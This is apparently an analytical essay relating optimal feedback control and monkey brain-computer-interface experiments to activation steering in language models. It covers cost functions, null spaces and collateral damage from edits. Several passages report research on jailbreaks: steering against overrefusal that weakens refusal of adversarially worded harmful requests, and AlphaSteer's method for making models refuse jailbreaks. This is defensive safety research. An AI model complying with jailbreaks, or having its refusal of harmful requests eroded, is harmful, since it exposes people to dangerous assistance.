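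Defenders of optimal feedback control can answer most of these findings by adding terms to the cost function. Relearning a muscle pattern may carry a cost, and a wandering aim may bring useful information. Both suggestions are reasonable, but if defenders add a term for every surprising movement, the theory no longer rules anything out. It makes a real prediction only when someone fixes the cost function before seeing the data. With simple cost functions fixed this way, the evidence still favors the theory for many ordinary movements. Van der Kooij and colleagues list supporting studies of reaching, walking, hand gestures and force production.

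### Where the null space is known exactly

Large populations of neurons drive the muscles, and their activity has far more dimensions than the movements it produces. Some evidence suggests that this activity drifts too. *Motor Variability Arises from a Slow Random Walk in Neural State* (2014) separates the movements of professional baseball pitchers and reaching monkeys into a slowly wandering average and fast fluctuations around it. Activity in the monkeys' motor areas before a movement had a similar structure. But nobody knows exactly which patterns of neural activity have the same effect on the muscles during a normal reach, so it's unclear whether the activity is drifting in a direction that matters.

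Hennig, Golub and colleagues (2018), in *Constraints on neural redundancy*, avoided this problem by building the readout themselves. They recorded from 85 to 94 neural units at a time in the motor cortex of three rhesus monkeys. From each recording they extracted the ten dimensions that captured most of the activity the units shared. A computer turned two of these dimensions into the velocity of a cursor, which the monkeys steered to targets by brain activity alone. The other eight were output-null directions, meaning that activity could change along them without affecting the cursor.

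In each session, a monkey used one readout for 200 to 400 trials. The researchers then switched to another readout, which took the cursor's velocity from different dimensions, and gave the monkey 400 to 600 trials to learn it. They analyzed 42 sessions in which the monkey learned to control the cursor stably. A monkey might misjudge which dimensions moved the cursor, so they estimated its understanding of the readout and used that estimate to define the null directions. The results also held when they used the true readout to define them.

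Hennig and colleagues then asked what the monkeys did with the eight free dimensions under the new readout. They used each of six hypotheses to predict the distribution of activity for each direction of cursor movement. They compared these predictions with the observed distributions on a scale from 0% error for a perfect match to 100% for a complete mismatch. With the data available, the lowest achievable error was about 6.7%.

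| Hypothesis | Output-null activity | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal firing | Whatever moves the cursor with the fewest spikes | 73.2% |
| Uncontrolled, uniform | Anything the neurons can physically produce, all equally likely | 56.6% |
| Minimal deviation | As close as possible to one fixed baseline pattern | 30.9% |
| Uncontrolled, empirical | Drawn at random from all activity under the old readout | 23.8% |
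| Persistent strategy | The old pattern for that direction, corrected only where the cursor requires it | 17.4% |
| Fixed distribution | What used to accompany the same activity in the two cursor dimensions | 13.4% |

The fixed distribution hypothesis had the lowest error in 41 of the 42 sessions. Under this hypothesis, the null and relevant dimensions are coupled, so activity in the two cursor dimensions predicts the distribution of activity in the other eight. That distribution is the one that accompanied the same activity under the old readout, even though the old readout used different dimensions to move the cursor.

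Three of the losing hypotheses, the two uncontrolled versions and the persistent strategy, incorporate minimal intervention. The 56.6% error is only weak evidence against the principle, because it depends on the extreme assumption that all redundant activity is equally likely. Under minimal intervention, a controller leaves redundant activity alone, but the principle doesn't specify what that activity will look like. The persistent strategy is a fairer version, and its error was within four percentage points of the winning hypothesis's. On these errors alone, minimal intervention would be a respectable approximation, though less accurate than the winning hypothesis.

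The changes in variance are harder to reconcile with the principle. Some dimensions moved the cursor under the old readout but no longer mattered under the new one. If the monkeys had been suppressing variation in these dimensions to control the cursor, they could now stop, so the uncontrolled hypotheses predict that the variance should grow. The monkeys learned the new task, but the variance in these dimensions fell slightly, and it hardly changed in dimensions that went from irrelevant to relevant.

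Hennig and colleagues suggest two ways optimal feedback control could still hold. The first is a different cost function, which has the drawback already mentioned. The second is to treat motor cortex activity as the thing being controlled and signals from other brain areas as the commands. Suppose one incoming signal changes the sum of two coordinates by u and their difference by u/2. Removing an error of 2 in the sum then shifts the difference by 1, although the task doesn't involve the difference. Even an optimal controller would produce coupled activity here, because it can't change the sum alone. Hennig and colleagues did not test the second option.

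The monkeys also had only an hour or two with each new readout, and weeks of practice might loosen the coupling. Activity in the null directions had no effect on the cursor, but other parts of the brain may receive it and use it for something else. Hennig and colleagues can rule out arm movement, since the monkeys' arms were still, but they can't rule out every other use.

### From motor cortex to activations

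A language model's activation has more in common with this neural population than with an arm, because later stages combine its entries and training has shaped which patterns occur together. The best evidence for minimal intervention therefore comes from the arm, which resembles a language model less.

The principle may still be good advice for steering, because the person editing an activation is the controller and can leave a redundant direction alone even if a monkey's brain would not. But small edits look safe partly because we assume that an editor can change the reading for the target behavior and sensibly leave everything else as it was, and the cursor experiment casts doubt on that assumption.

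A minimal-norm edit works much like the persistent strategy, since it changes the reading but leaves the activations unchanged along every output-null direction. In the monkeys, activity in the null dimensions usually varied with activity in the cursor dimensions. If a language model's activations are coupled in a similar way, a minimal-norm edit will tend to create combinations that the model rarely produces on its own. Hennig and colleagues never inserted such combinations into a monkey's brain, so their data can't show whether the combinations would cause harm. In a language model, any harm would depend on what the later layers do with the directions the edit left unchanged.

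## What counts as task-relevant inside a language model

Whether a direction is irrelevant depends on the task. Researchers set the reaching task for the arm and the cursor task for the monkeys. A language model's task is much less obvious, and the choice of task determines which directions an edit can safely ignore.

### From arm to activation

Skifstad and colleagues have already written out most of the correspondence, since their steering method is a linear quadratic regulator for a language model. The state is the activation of the last token, z, and time is the layer number. The network's weights, which never change, take the place of the body. The edit u is the command:

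z at the next layer = φ(z) + u

Here φ stands for everything the layer does to the activation. The cost function uses a matrix Q to penalize deviations of the activation from a target and a matrix R to penalize edits.

| In the theory | In a reach | In a steered model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Joint positions, velocities, muscle forces | Activations at the current layer |
| Time | Milliseconds until the movement ends | Layers, then tokens until the answer ends |
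| Body | Bones and muscles | The fixed weights |
| Command | Signals to the muscles | The edit |
| Task cost | Distance from fingertip to cup | Shortfall in the target behavior |
| Effort | Size of the command | Usually the length of the edit |
| Noise | Grows with the command | None within a forward pass |

In some ways a language model fits the theory better than an arm does. Todorov and Jordan's general law needs a command that enters the dynamics linearly, and an added vector does so exactly. The editor can read every number in the activation without delay or noise and compute each layer's Jacobian from the weights. The editor can also change each number separately, a freedom the monkeys' brains may not have had, so B in the general law is the identity matrix.

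Time fits less neatly, because a language model runs through its layers for each token and through the tokens of its answer. Skifstad and colleagues plan over the layers and run the controller again for each new token. But the model also reads every token it has already produced, so an edit that changes the first word of an answer can still affect the text two hundred words later. Strictly, the cost-to-go at layer 10 should include the rest of the answer. Skifstad and colleagues suggest treating the random choice of each token as a disturbance, which seems reasonable, though the edit itself affects how likely each choice is. The last token's activation also isn't the whole state, since attention reads the activations of earlier tokens.

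Noise and effort are the parts of motor control that match language models worst. A forward pass (one run through all the layers) has no motor noise, because the same input with the same edit gives the same activations. The nearest equivalent is error in the steering vector, which is only an estimate. If the estimated direction is off by e, an edit of strength α is off by αe, so the error grows with the strength of the edit, just as motor noise grows with the strength of the command to a muscle. Unlike motor noise, which varies from one movement to the next, the error in a steering vector is the same for every token and every prompt.

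As for effort, adding a vector takes none. Skifstad and colleagues treat Q and R as settings to tune by experiment, and nothing in the model fixes their values. This matters a good deal, as the general law shows. Without noise, and with B equal to the identity, the best small edit is approximately

u = −R⁻¹v_x

where v_x is again the slope of the cost-to-go. If an edit spares some direction, it does so because of v_x or because of R. Suppose the cost-to-go covers only the target behavior, and R charges the same for every direction, so that the price of an edit is its squared length times a constant. Then nothing in the formula refers to grammar, arithmetic or honesty. Edit length is standing in for effort, and effort in turn is standing in for damage. A long edit probably does more damage than a short one in the same direction, but that gives no reason to think that two edits of equal length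 in different directions do equal damage.

### Untouched, free to vary, or unrepaired

"Leave this direction uncorrected" can mean different things to someone editing a model, and the meanings are easy to confuse. Suppose an activation has two numbers, x and y, where x is the target reading. The edit adds 1 to x, and the next layer keeps x as it is and adds half of x to y.

The edit leaves y *untouched* if it has no component in that direction. Adding (1, 0) passes this test.

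The value of y also varies naturally across ordinary prompts, perhaps from −3 to 3 depending on their subject. An edit leaves y *free to vary* if it preserves that spread. Adding (1, 0) to every activation preserves it, whereas replacing each activation with the average activation of prompts that show the behavior gives every prompt the same y.

The edit also does damage later. The next layer adds half of the extra x to y, which leaves y 0.5 higher than it would have been. Another edit could subtract the 0.5. Without that edit, the disturbance stays *unrepaired*.

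Most of the evidence from movement research is about which dimensions are free to vary, because uncontrolled manifold analysis measures that freedom. People who recommend small edits are mostly thinking of directions the edit leaves untouched. But many side effects probably come from disturbances that nobody corrected.

Real methods mix the three. A fixed steering vector leaves every direction free to vary, including the target direction, where some correction would be useful. The controller of Skifstad and colleagues is more selective. Its edit is

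u = (β* − v'z)Kv

where v'z is the target reading, β* is the desired reading, and K is a matrix computed in advance. Only the reading depends on the prompt, so two prompts with the same reading get the same edit however much they differ otherwise. All the other directions are free to vary. They are not untouched, however, because K generally turns the edit away from v. Nor does the controller repair knock-on disturbances as they arise. At each layer it takes the activation as it finds it and measures only how far the target reading is from the desired one. K can allow for some of these disturbances ahead of time, but only if Q penalizes them.

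### Irrelevant to which task?

Suppose the target reading is the sum of two numbers, as in the earlier example, and an edit has to raise it by 2. These three edits all do so:

| Edit | Length | Change in x1 | Change in x2 | Change in x1 − x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A controller whose cost function includes only the target reading and the length of the edit chooses (1, 1). If the model's arithmetic depends on x1, this edit disturbs it. A controller that correctly applies the minimal intervention principle leaves that disturbance uncorrected, because restoring x1 would take effort and bring the sum no closer to its target.

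Deciding what counts as task-relevant is the main obstacle to applying the theory to language models. In the general law, a dimension is irrelevant if it does not affect the chosen cost function. If that function covers only the target behavior, all the model's other abilities count as irrelevant, and the principle permits any amount of damage to those abilities.

The obvious remedy is to include the other abilities in the cost function. If it includes an ability that depends on x1, the best edit becomes (0, 2), which is longer but leaves x1 alone. If it instead includes an ability that depends on x1 − x2, the best edit is (1, 1) again. If it includes both at equal weight and ignores the edit's length, the best edit is (0.8, 1.2), which disturbs each a little. Whether an edit counts as harmful therefore depends on which abilities the cost function includes.

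Where the list goes in the formula also matters. If arithmetic is part of the task cost, the controller would also intervene on prompts where the unedited model was about to get a sum wrong. Putting arithmetic in R instead penalizes only changes that the edit itself causes. Someone who wants steering to leave the model's other abilities unchanged should therefore put them in R, as a sensitivity matrix M for which u'Mu approximates the harm that an edit u does to those abilities.

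Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, build their measure of harm in much this way. Each feature the model represents has a direction f and an importance w(f), and the harm of moving an activation from h to x is the average of

w(f) × (f'(x − h))²

over all features other than the target. They point out that the weights can depend on the task or the user. They also point out that giving every feature the same weight does not make every direction equally costly: if many features lie close together, a step toward the cluster disturbs all of them. Since nobody can list every feature, their method substitutes statistics of the model's ordinary activations. That is a list too, in effect. It gives most protection to the directions in which ordinary activations are largest, whether or not those directions matter most to the person steering.

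Other methods require researchers to specify which abilities to protect. *STR* (2026) replaces one of the model's feedforward steps with a newly trained substitute, and the training includes examples of behaviors that steering should leave unchanged. This training does not directly protect behaviors missing from those examples, though they may remain intact by chance or because they resemble ones that were included.

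A fairly short list of behaviors might catch many of the side effects of steering, because the side effects that Ong and colleagues measured across 67 behaviors were far from independent. One pattern, roughly a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variance. By a standard measure of dimensionality, the side effects had between 4.6 and 4.9 effective dimensions, compared with 23 to 26 after shuffling. But about half of the significant side effects remained largely unchanged when Ong and colleagues removed the dominant pattern, and the safety behaviors, which are the most important to catch, sat in quite different places in different model families.

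Their results also show that side effects can't be reliably predicted from whether two steering vectors point in similar directions. The best measure of similarity accounted for at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Similarity is the same whichever vector comes first, so it can't capture side effects that depend on which trait is steered. On one model, steering toward thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, between 18% and 26% had effects with opposite signs.

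### Lists that were too short

If relevance depends on the list, then different lists should give different verdicts on the same steering, and they do.

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) applied five steering methods to three models and tested them on 17 datasets. They steered for harmfulness, hallucination or bias, and summarized the side effects as the root-mean-square change on all the other behaviors tested. For reasoning, which they tested with science and expert-level exam questions, the change stayed below 2% in every case. Social behaviors, such as flattering the user or trying to prolong the conversation, and judgments about morality and politics changed most, so testing only reasoning would have missed the largest side effects. In the worst category, the change exceeded 10% on Llama-3.1-8B and was around 5% on the other two models.

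Siu and colleagues' political measure also shows that a change is not always a harm. When they steered against hallucination, Gemma-2-2B's political answers moved to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's moved to the right. They had to choose a direction for scoring these answers, and they say openly that the choice was arbitrary. Anyone using a sensitivity matrix would still have to decide how much a political shift in either direction should count against an edit.

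Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) reached a similar result with longer texts in *Beyond Multiple Choice*. They steered thirteen models, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, while the models summarized chats, news stories and scientific papers. Steering was effective for topic, sentiment and readability, but not for toxicity. On news stories, steering at a strength of 2 raised the average sentiment of a small Llama model's summaries from −0.08 to 0.79, while a prompt asking for optimism raised it only to 0.27.

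Judged by those four properties alone, the steering looked quite precise. Toxicity steering also made summaries more negative, but otherwise each vector mostly affected only the property it targeted. However, strong steering made the summaries less faithful to the source. At strengths above 2, quality dropped substantially in all the models. They first invented facts that suited the steering, such as good news that was not in the article, and at higher strengths they repeated the same few words. In larger models, these failures began at higher strengths. Steering for sentiment caused more invention than steering for readability, as one might expect, because a writer can simplify a story without changing what happened in it.

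The invented good news shows what a narrow cost function permits. If the only goal is a cheerful summary, a made-up happy ending meets it. Braun and colleagues used automatic measures, which can miss subtle inventions, so the problem may begin at lower steering strengths than their scores suggest.

For social bias, even the target measure can mislead. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues found that steering suppressed stereotypes as intended in models that had only been pretrained, but mostly suppressed unrelated outputs in models that had also been fine-tuned. Aggregate scores hid the difference. They suspect that fine-tuning stretches the space of activations and entangles unrelated behaviors. Whether or not this explanation is correct, a controller that minimizes a bias score may lower it by suppressing unrelated outputs rather than stereotypes.

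Even a list of several biases can leave out some that matter. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) covers four ways of reducing a chosen bias, including prompting and interventions inside the model, across ten models. It reports that reducing one bias frequently made others worse, and that the new harm was sometimes larger than the one it replaced.

### One ability, different inputs

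All these failures suggest writing a longer list of abilities, but *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) reports a problem that a longer list doesn't obviously fix. The paper uses *specificity* to mean how well steering changes only what it should, and tests it at three levels. General specificity covers fluency and unrelated skills. Control specificity covers the ability most closely related to the target, which a careless edit is most likely to break. Robustness specificity covers that same ability on unusual or adversarial inputs.

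The main example is overrefusal, where a model turns down harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The target behavior is helping with more of these requests, and the related ability is refusing requests that are actually harmful. The experiments tested five steering methods on four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, with vectors computed from 256 examples.

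Goyal and Daumé found that the steered models were consistently less safe than the unsteered ones on harmful requests with adversarial wording added, even though the steering had passed the usual checks. Compliance with harmless requests rose by between 4 and 32 percentage points. MMLU accuracy changed by between −7 and +3 points with four of the five methods. Safety on the same harmful requests without the adversarial wording changed by between −10 and +5 points, and most of the drops were not statistically significant.

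The activations seem to explain part of the results. Activations for adversarially worded requests lie close to those for harmless ones in the two dimensions along which activations vary most, so an edit that makes the model more willing to help with harmless requests affects the adversarial ones too. This closeness is consistent with the results, but two dimensions out of thousands are too few to confirm the explanation.

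Goyal and Daumé found the same pattern in a task with no attacker. A model reads a passage that contradicts what it learned in training, and the target is to answer from the passage. The related ability is answering from memory when there is no passage. In the robustness test, the passage is on a similar subject but doesn't answer the question, for instance a sentence about the 1996 basketball champions when the question is about 1994. Here are the unsteered accuracies, with the range of changes across the five methods:

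| Model | Answers from the passage | From memory, no passage | From memory, distracting passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.35 (+0.17 to +0.22) | 0.49 (−0.06 to +0.03) | 0.46 (−0.25 to −0.21) |
| Qwen 7B | 0.55 (+0.21 to +0.27) | 0.42 (−0.03 to +0.05) | 0.25 (−0.24 to −0.17) |
| Llama 3B | 0.52 (+0.08 to +0.15) | 0.32 (−0.07 to 0.00) | 0.22 (−0.18 to −0.14) |
| Gemma 2B | 0.55 (+0.08 to +0.14) | 0.18 (−0.04 to +0.02) | 0.14 (−0.13 to −0.10) |

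The models still seem able to answer from memory until the input includes a distracting passage. Accuracy then falls by roughly half in the largest model and to nearly zero in some of the others. The list already included "answering from memory", but it didn't include the kind of input on which the edit would do harm.

In the experiments I have described so far from this work, the training data included examples of the related ability, such as refusals of harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé also ran the overrefusal experiment without the help of these examples, and on the whole the results changed little.

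The average hides a difference between methods. The difference-in-means vector is a subtraction of averages, so adding refusals to the data shifts an average without penalizing anything. This did not improve safety on plainly harmful requests on any of the four models. Another method, the supervised steering vector, adjusts its vector until the model reproduces the example answers. Each added refusal therefore acts as a term in the cost function, and adding refusals raised safety by 3 to 8 points on every model. The target effect was also smaller, so some of the safety gain may come from weaker steering. On Qwen 7B, MMLU accuracy fell by 29 points with the refusals in the training data and by 3 points without them. This is a single model, and steering strength may have differed between the two runs, but the theory would predict such a drop in an ability that the cost function leaves out.

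Harmless changes to the input can also expose damage from steering. Yang and colleagues computed steering vectors from English text, then gave the models prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Difference-in-means steering had almost the same effect on the target in the new languages as in English, a gain of 0.31 points on a two-point scale. But relevance to the user's instruction fell by 0.61 points in the new languages, compared with 0.27 in English, and fluency fell by 0.58 points, compared with 0.26. Relevance fell more in the new languages for 11 of the 13 methods they compared.

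Each entry on the list therefore has to include both an ability and the inputs on which the model should keep it. In the theory, the slope and curvature of the cost-to-go depend on the activation, so a sensitivity matrix measured on one set of prompts may be wrong for another.

### Four predictions

With a list in place, the theory makes claims that experiments could prove wrong:

1. Among edits with equal target effect, harm follows the sensitivity-weighted displacement u'Mu, not the length of the edit.
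2. Components of an edit in directions that no listed task reads are harmless to the listed tasks.
3. Feedback edits do less harm than fixed edits with the same target effect.
4. Restoring every other dimension to its unedited value weakens the target effect.

Prediction 1 has some indirect support. Ong and colleagues used only unsteered text to fit a linear map from the layer they edited to one four or five layers later. They passed each steering vector through the map and compared the result with a linear probe for each behavior. Among the 10% of side effects it ranked largest, this method correctly predicted the direction of change in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The way later layers process an edit evidently matters. However, knowing which behaviors are easily disturbed predicted the size of a side effect better than this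 method did.

The formula u'Mu also assigns the same harm to an edit and its opposite. But in tests by Yang and colleagues, weak steering sometimes improved other scores, and reversing the direction removed or reversed the gain. The prediction is therefore safer if "harm" means the squared change in a score, whether the score rises or falls. If it means lost performance, a weak edit can have negative harm, so the formula also needs a linear term.

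For small edits, and on the inputs where M was measured, Prediction 2 follows from algebra, because if M gives zero for a direction n, adding n to an edit leaves u'Mu unchanged. With a larger edit, or at a later token, the model's behavior may depend on n. Random directions had a tiny effect in the experiments of Ong and colleagues, which fits the prediction. Those directions probably missed what the listed behaviors depend on, but nobody checked.

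Whether Prediction 3 holds depends on what "the same target effect" means. Suppose four prompts have target readings of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the goal is 3, and harm equals the squared length of the edit. A feedback edit adds 3, 2, 1 and 0, for an average harm of 3.5. A fixed edit that gets every prompt to at least 3 has to add 3 each time, for a harm of 9. But if the readings only have to *average* 3, a fixed edit of 1.5 is enough, and its harm is 2.25. Feedback therefore does less harm than a fixed edit when every answer has to meet the standard, but more when only the average does. In motor control, each movement nearly always has to succeed individually, since a person who reaches too far for one cup and not far enough for the next misses both.

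Braun and colleagues tried a simple feedback edit that skipped any token whose activation was already further along the steering direction than the average example of the behavior. Text quality fell less, but the steering was also weaker. Because the effects on the target behavior weren't matched, this comparison doesn't test the prediction.

Prediction 4 concerns the disturbances that an edit leaves uncorrected. In the example with x and y, adding 1 to x raised y by 0.5 at the next layer. If the final behavior depends on x + y, the edit has an effect of 1.5, and a third of that comes from the change in y, even though it looks like a side effect. Resetting y to its unedited value therefore cuts the effect to 1. Todorov and Jordan's result about reference paths, with the unedited run as the path, is also evidence against resetting y. But their result covers target and effort combined, so a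 stronger edit might preserve the target effect.

Of the four, this one's failure would be the most welcome. If an editor could reset everything except the target reading and still get the full effect, the list would hardly matter, because the reset would also protect abilities that nobody had thought to include.

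## Directions that seem to have no effect

According to Prediction 2, an edit can safely include anything in directions that no listed task reads. However, work on steering uses "null space" to mean two different things, and only one of them is safe to edit.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, h1 and h2, and the output is y = h1 + 2h2. On every ordinary prompt h2 is zero, as in (1, 0), (2, 0) and (−3, 0).

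Suppose the output is y = x₁ + 2x₂ and ordinary activations lie along (1, 0). An *output-null direction* is one in which small changes leave the output unchanged. In this example it is (2, −1), because adding it changes y by 2 − 2 = 0. An *input-null direction* is one in which a given set of activations has no component. In this example it is (0, 1). No nonzero edit is null in both senses, and moving one unit along the input-null direction raises y by 2, twice as much as moving one unit along (1, 0).

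Finding an output-null direction requires knowing what the later layers do, while finding an input-null direction requires only a sample of activations. An editor can write in an output-null direction without changing the output. An input-null direction is useful for reading, because if the size of an edit depends only on h2, ordinary prompts get no edit. Writing in an input-null direction is risky, which is a concern for any method that protects a direction according to how much ordinary activations use it, as Nguyen and colleagues' method does.

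### How large is the kernel?

A small edit n changes the output by approximately Jn, where J is the Jacobian. The output-null directions are those for which Jn = 0, and together they form the kernel of J. The rank of J is the number of independent ways in which the output can respond. The rank-nullity theorem connects the two:

dimension of the kernel = length of the activation − rank of J

If the output is a list of 67 behaviour scores and the activation has 4,096 numbers, the kernel has at least 4,029 dimensions. But if the output is the full set of logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities for every possible next token, there are tens of thousands of outputs. The rank could then be 4,096, which would leave only zero in the kernel, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any free dimensions in this case.

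Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use the kernel to argue that a steering vector can't be uniquely determined from its effects. If v steers the model and n is in the kernel, then v + n steers it equally well, at least for small edits. The algebra is right whenever the kernel contains a nonzero vector, but the Jacobian changes from prompt to prompt, so n has to lie in the kernel for every prompt.

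They estimate that the kernel takes up 86% to 94% of the activation space, but the estimate comes from the wrong null space. They collected activations on 200 prompts and counted the directions in which these varied appreciably, finding 57 to 63 in Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5-3B. This measures input-null directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the two spaces coincide, and in the two-number example they don't. Besides, if each prompt supplies one activation, 200 prompts can't span more than 200 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions. The method would then find at least 95% of the space to be null whatever the later layers did. (The published percentages also contain a slip. A rank of 57 out of 4,096 leaves 98.6%, and the published figures are what one gets by dividing by 1,000.)

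### Adding random directions

The main experiment does not depend on that estimate. For each of five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness), Venkatesh and Kurapath computed a difference-in-means vector v at the model's middle layer. They then drew random vectors of length 1 at right angles to v. On 100 new prompts, they compared steering with v alone to steering with v plus a random vector. Automatic classifiers scored how strongly each answer showed the trait.

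Cohen's d measures the difference between two sets of scores as the gap between their averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, anything below 0.2 is negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.119 on Llama and 0.131 on Qwen. Two independent sets of 100 scores would differ by about 0.11 on average by chance, so the random vectors may have had no effect on the traits at all.

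That is much weaker than having no effect on the output. A vector of length 1 spread over 4,096 numbers changes each of them by about 0.016. The result means little without the length of the activations, which the paper does not report. Adding this vector to a typical activation of length 10 would be a modest edit, but if the typical length were 100, hardly any direction would show an effect.

A vector at right angles to v isn't necessarily in the kernel either. In the two-number example, (0, 1) is at right angles to (1, 0) and changes the output more. A random vector probably leaves the trait score nearly unchanged just because there are so many dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a component of about 0.016 along any direction chosen beforehand, so it has little effect on whatever formality depends on. This would be true even if the kernel contained only the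 zero vector.

The experiment also scored only the trait being steered, so it could not detect side effects. A separate test in the paper comes closer to detecting them because it measures how far all the logits move. It uses random vectors of the same length as v. Adding one moved the logits between 54% and 105% as far as steering had, whereas a vector in the kernel would not have moved them.

Venkatesh and Kurapath read this test differently. They point out that adding a random vector to v moves the logits 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as replacing v with a random vector does. But replacing v also removes its effect, so it should move the logits farther. For formality on Llama, steering moved the logits by 119 and the added vector moved them by 64. If those two movements are at right angles, the replacement should move the logits by √(119² + 64²), or about 135, and the measured distance was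 137. The ratio is therefore about what two unrelated directions would produce, and is no reason to think that either is null.

Some of the trait scores support the same conclusion. When the authors tested prompts from several settings, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on prompts like those used to make the vector. They attribute this to noisier classifier scores for these traits. But d is already divided by the standard deviation, so more noise should make it smaller.

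The experiment suggests that random error in a steering vector is unlikely to spoil the target effect, but the error may still have other harmful effects.

### Reading from input-null directions

AlphaSteer, a method from Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, uses input-null directions for reading, which is what they are good for. Its purpose is to make a model refuse jailbreaks, harmful requests disguised to get past its safety training, without making it refuse anything else. It works as follows:

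1. Compute a refusal vector r by subtracting the average activation on harmful prompts the model answered from the average on harmful prompts it refused.
2. Collect activations at the last token of some 14,000 harmless prompts, and find the 60% of directions in which these activations are smallest.
3. Build a matrix P that keeps only the part of an activation in those directions.
4. Using 2,000 harmful prompts, fit a matrix W so that WPh comes as close as possible to r, with a penalty on size to prevent overfitting.
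5. While the model runs, add λWPh to the activation h in selected middle layers, where λ sets the strength.

In the two-number example, suppose harmful prompts produce activations such as (2, 1). P keeps only the second number, and W multiplies it by r. A harmless prompt at (2, 0) gets no edit, and a harmful one at (2, 1) gets the whole refusal vector. The refusal vector itself is not null in any sense. Added to every prompt, it does enormous damage, as the middle columns for refusal and ability show:

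| Model | Jailbreaks refused, unsteered | With r added to everything | With AlphaSteer | Ability score, unsteered | With r added to everything | With AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 100% | 92% | 67.1 | 29.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 100% | 97% | 77.6 | 19.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25% | 99% | 98% | 63.8 | 2.4 | 62.4 |

The ability score averages two math tests, a test of general helpfulness, and the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answers. The training data included none of the seven jailbreak types in the test. The math tests had only 100 questions each, so small differences could be due to chance, but the difference from the fixed vector is far too large for that.

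"Null" is an approximation here, since the 60% setting was chosen rather than measured from the model. On Llama, between 95.9% and 99.3% of the squared length of harmless test activations lay outside the directions treated as null. The component inside those directions therefore had 8% to 20% of the activation's length, so harmless prompts still get a small edit.

A direction can also look unused because the sample was too small. When Sheng and colleagues cut the harmless prompts from 14,000 to 3,000, Llama answered only 58% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests, down from 91%. With 1,000 prompts, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 84% to 46%. A sample of 3,000 activations can span at most 3,000 of the 4,096 dimensions, so at least 1,096 directions look unused even if the model uses them. Removing all the math prompts from the larger sample had less effect. GSM8K accuracy stayed at 84%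 on Llama and fell from 95% to 91% on Qwen.

### Steering without redirecting attention

AlphaSteer leaves harmless prompts unsteered, which doesn't help if the aim is to change the model's behavior on every prompt, for example to make it more truthful while it solves a math problem. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) instead try to remove the harmful part of the steering vector.

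Query-space steering works inside attention. Each attention step has several parallel units called heads. In each head, the current token has a vector called a query, and every token the head can use has a vector called a key. The dot product of the query with a key is that token's score, and the head converts the scores into weights that determine how much each token contributes to its output. The method adds a vector r to the query, which changes each score in proportion to the dot product of r with the key.

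Only differences between scores affect the attention weights. Suppose two tokens have the keys (1, 0) and (1, 2). Adding (1, 0) to the query raises both scores by 1, so the weights stay the same. Adding (0, 1) raises only the second score, by 2, so attention shifts toward the second token. A vector at right angles to every difference between keys is therefore null for attention. It is input-null with respect to the differences between keys and output-null with respect to the query, so the two notions agree in this case.

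Query-space steering acts only by changing attention, so a completely null vector has no effect. Luo and colleagues tried an approximate version, removing from r the directions in which keys vary most. The model's abilities recovered, but removing directions that accounted for as little as 20% of the variation eliminated most of the steering.

Their solution, called SKOP, is to prevent only one kind of change. On ordinary tasks, heads concentrate on a few tokens. In texts averaging about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of the attention. SKOP takes the differences between the keys of these focus tokens and the keys of the rest, and summarizes them in a matrix Σ. The average squared change in the gap between a focus token's score and another token's score is proportional to

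r'Σr

Σ is a sensitivity matrix in the sense of Prediction 1, measured for one kind of harm. SKOP removes from r the directions that account for 90% of Σ, but only in the 20% of heads where r would disturb attention most. Attention can still move among the focus tokens, which may be why steering still works.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the unsteered model averaged about 60% across four ability tests. Ordinary query-space steering reduced this to 27%, while SKOP kept it at 55%. The two methods had nearly identical effects on the target behaviors, scoring 65.9 and 66.1 on TruthfulQA and 2.51 and 2.55 on a four-point scale of power-seeking. The failures under ordinary steering fit the explanation. When asked for the total with tip on a $15 pizza delivery, the steered model replied that the cost of the pizza was not provided. In 11% of its answers to math problems, it wrongly claimed that information was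 missing, compared with 1% under SKOP.

SKOP shortens the steering vector by removing part of it, but the shorter length alone doesn't seem to explain why it preserves more ability. Luo and colleagues shrank the original vectors to the same length without changing their direction. The TruthfulQA score was almost the same (64.5, compared with 64.1 for SKOP), but average ability was 36.4%, compared with 62.6% for SKOP. They also steered the same heads with only the removed part, scaled to the length of the part SKOP keeps. The removed part had a slightly weaker target effect than the kept part (52.3 compared with 53.5) and left ability at 28.2% instead of 66.9%. This is good evidence for Prediction 1, because edits of equal length and similar target effect did very different amounts of damage.

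The examples used to compute Σ included 1,000 GSM8K problems, the same kind of problem used in one of the ability tests. However, computing Σ from examples in any single domain gave comparable results, which suggests that Σ captures something general about where these heads attend. The method doesn't carry over directly to vectors added to the residual stream, because those change queries, keys, values and feedforward steps all at once.

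### Null for now

Even a direction that really is output-null for a given prompt may not stay so.

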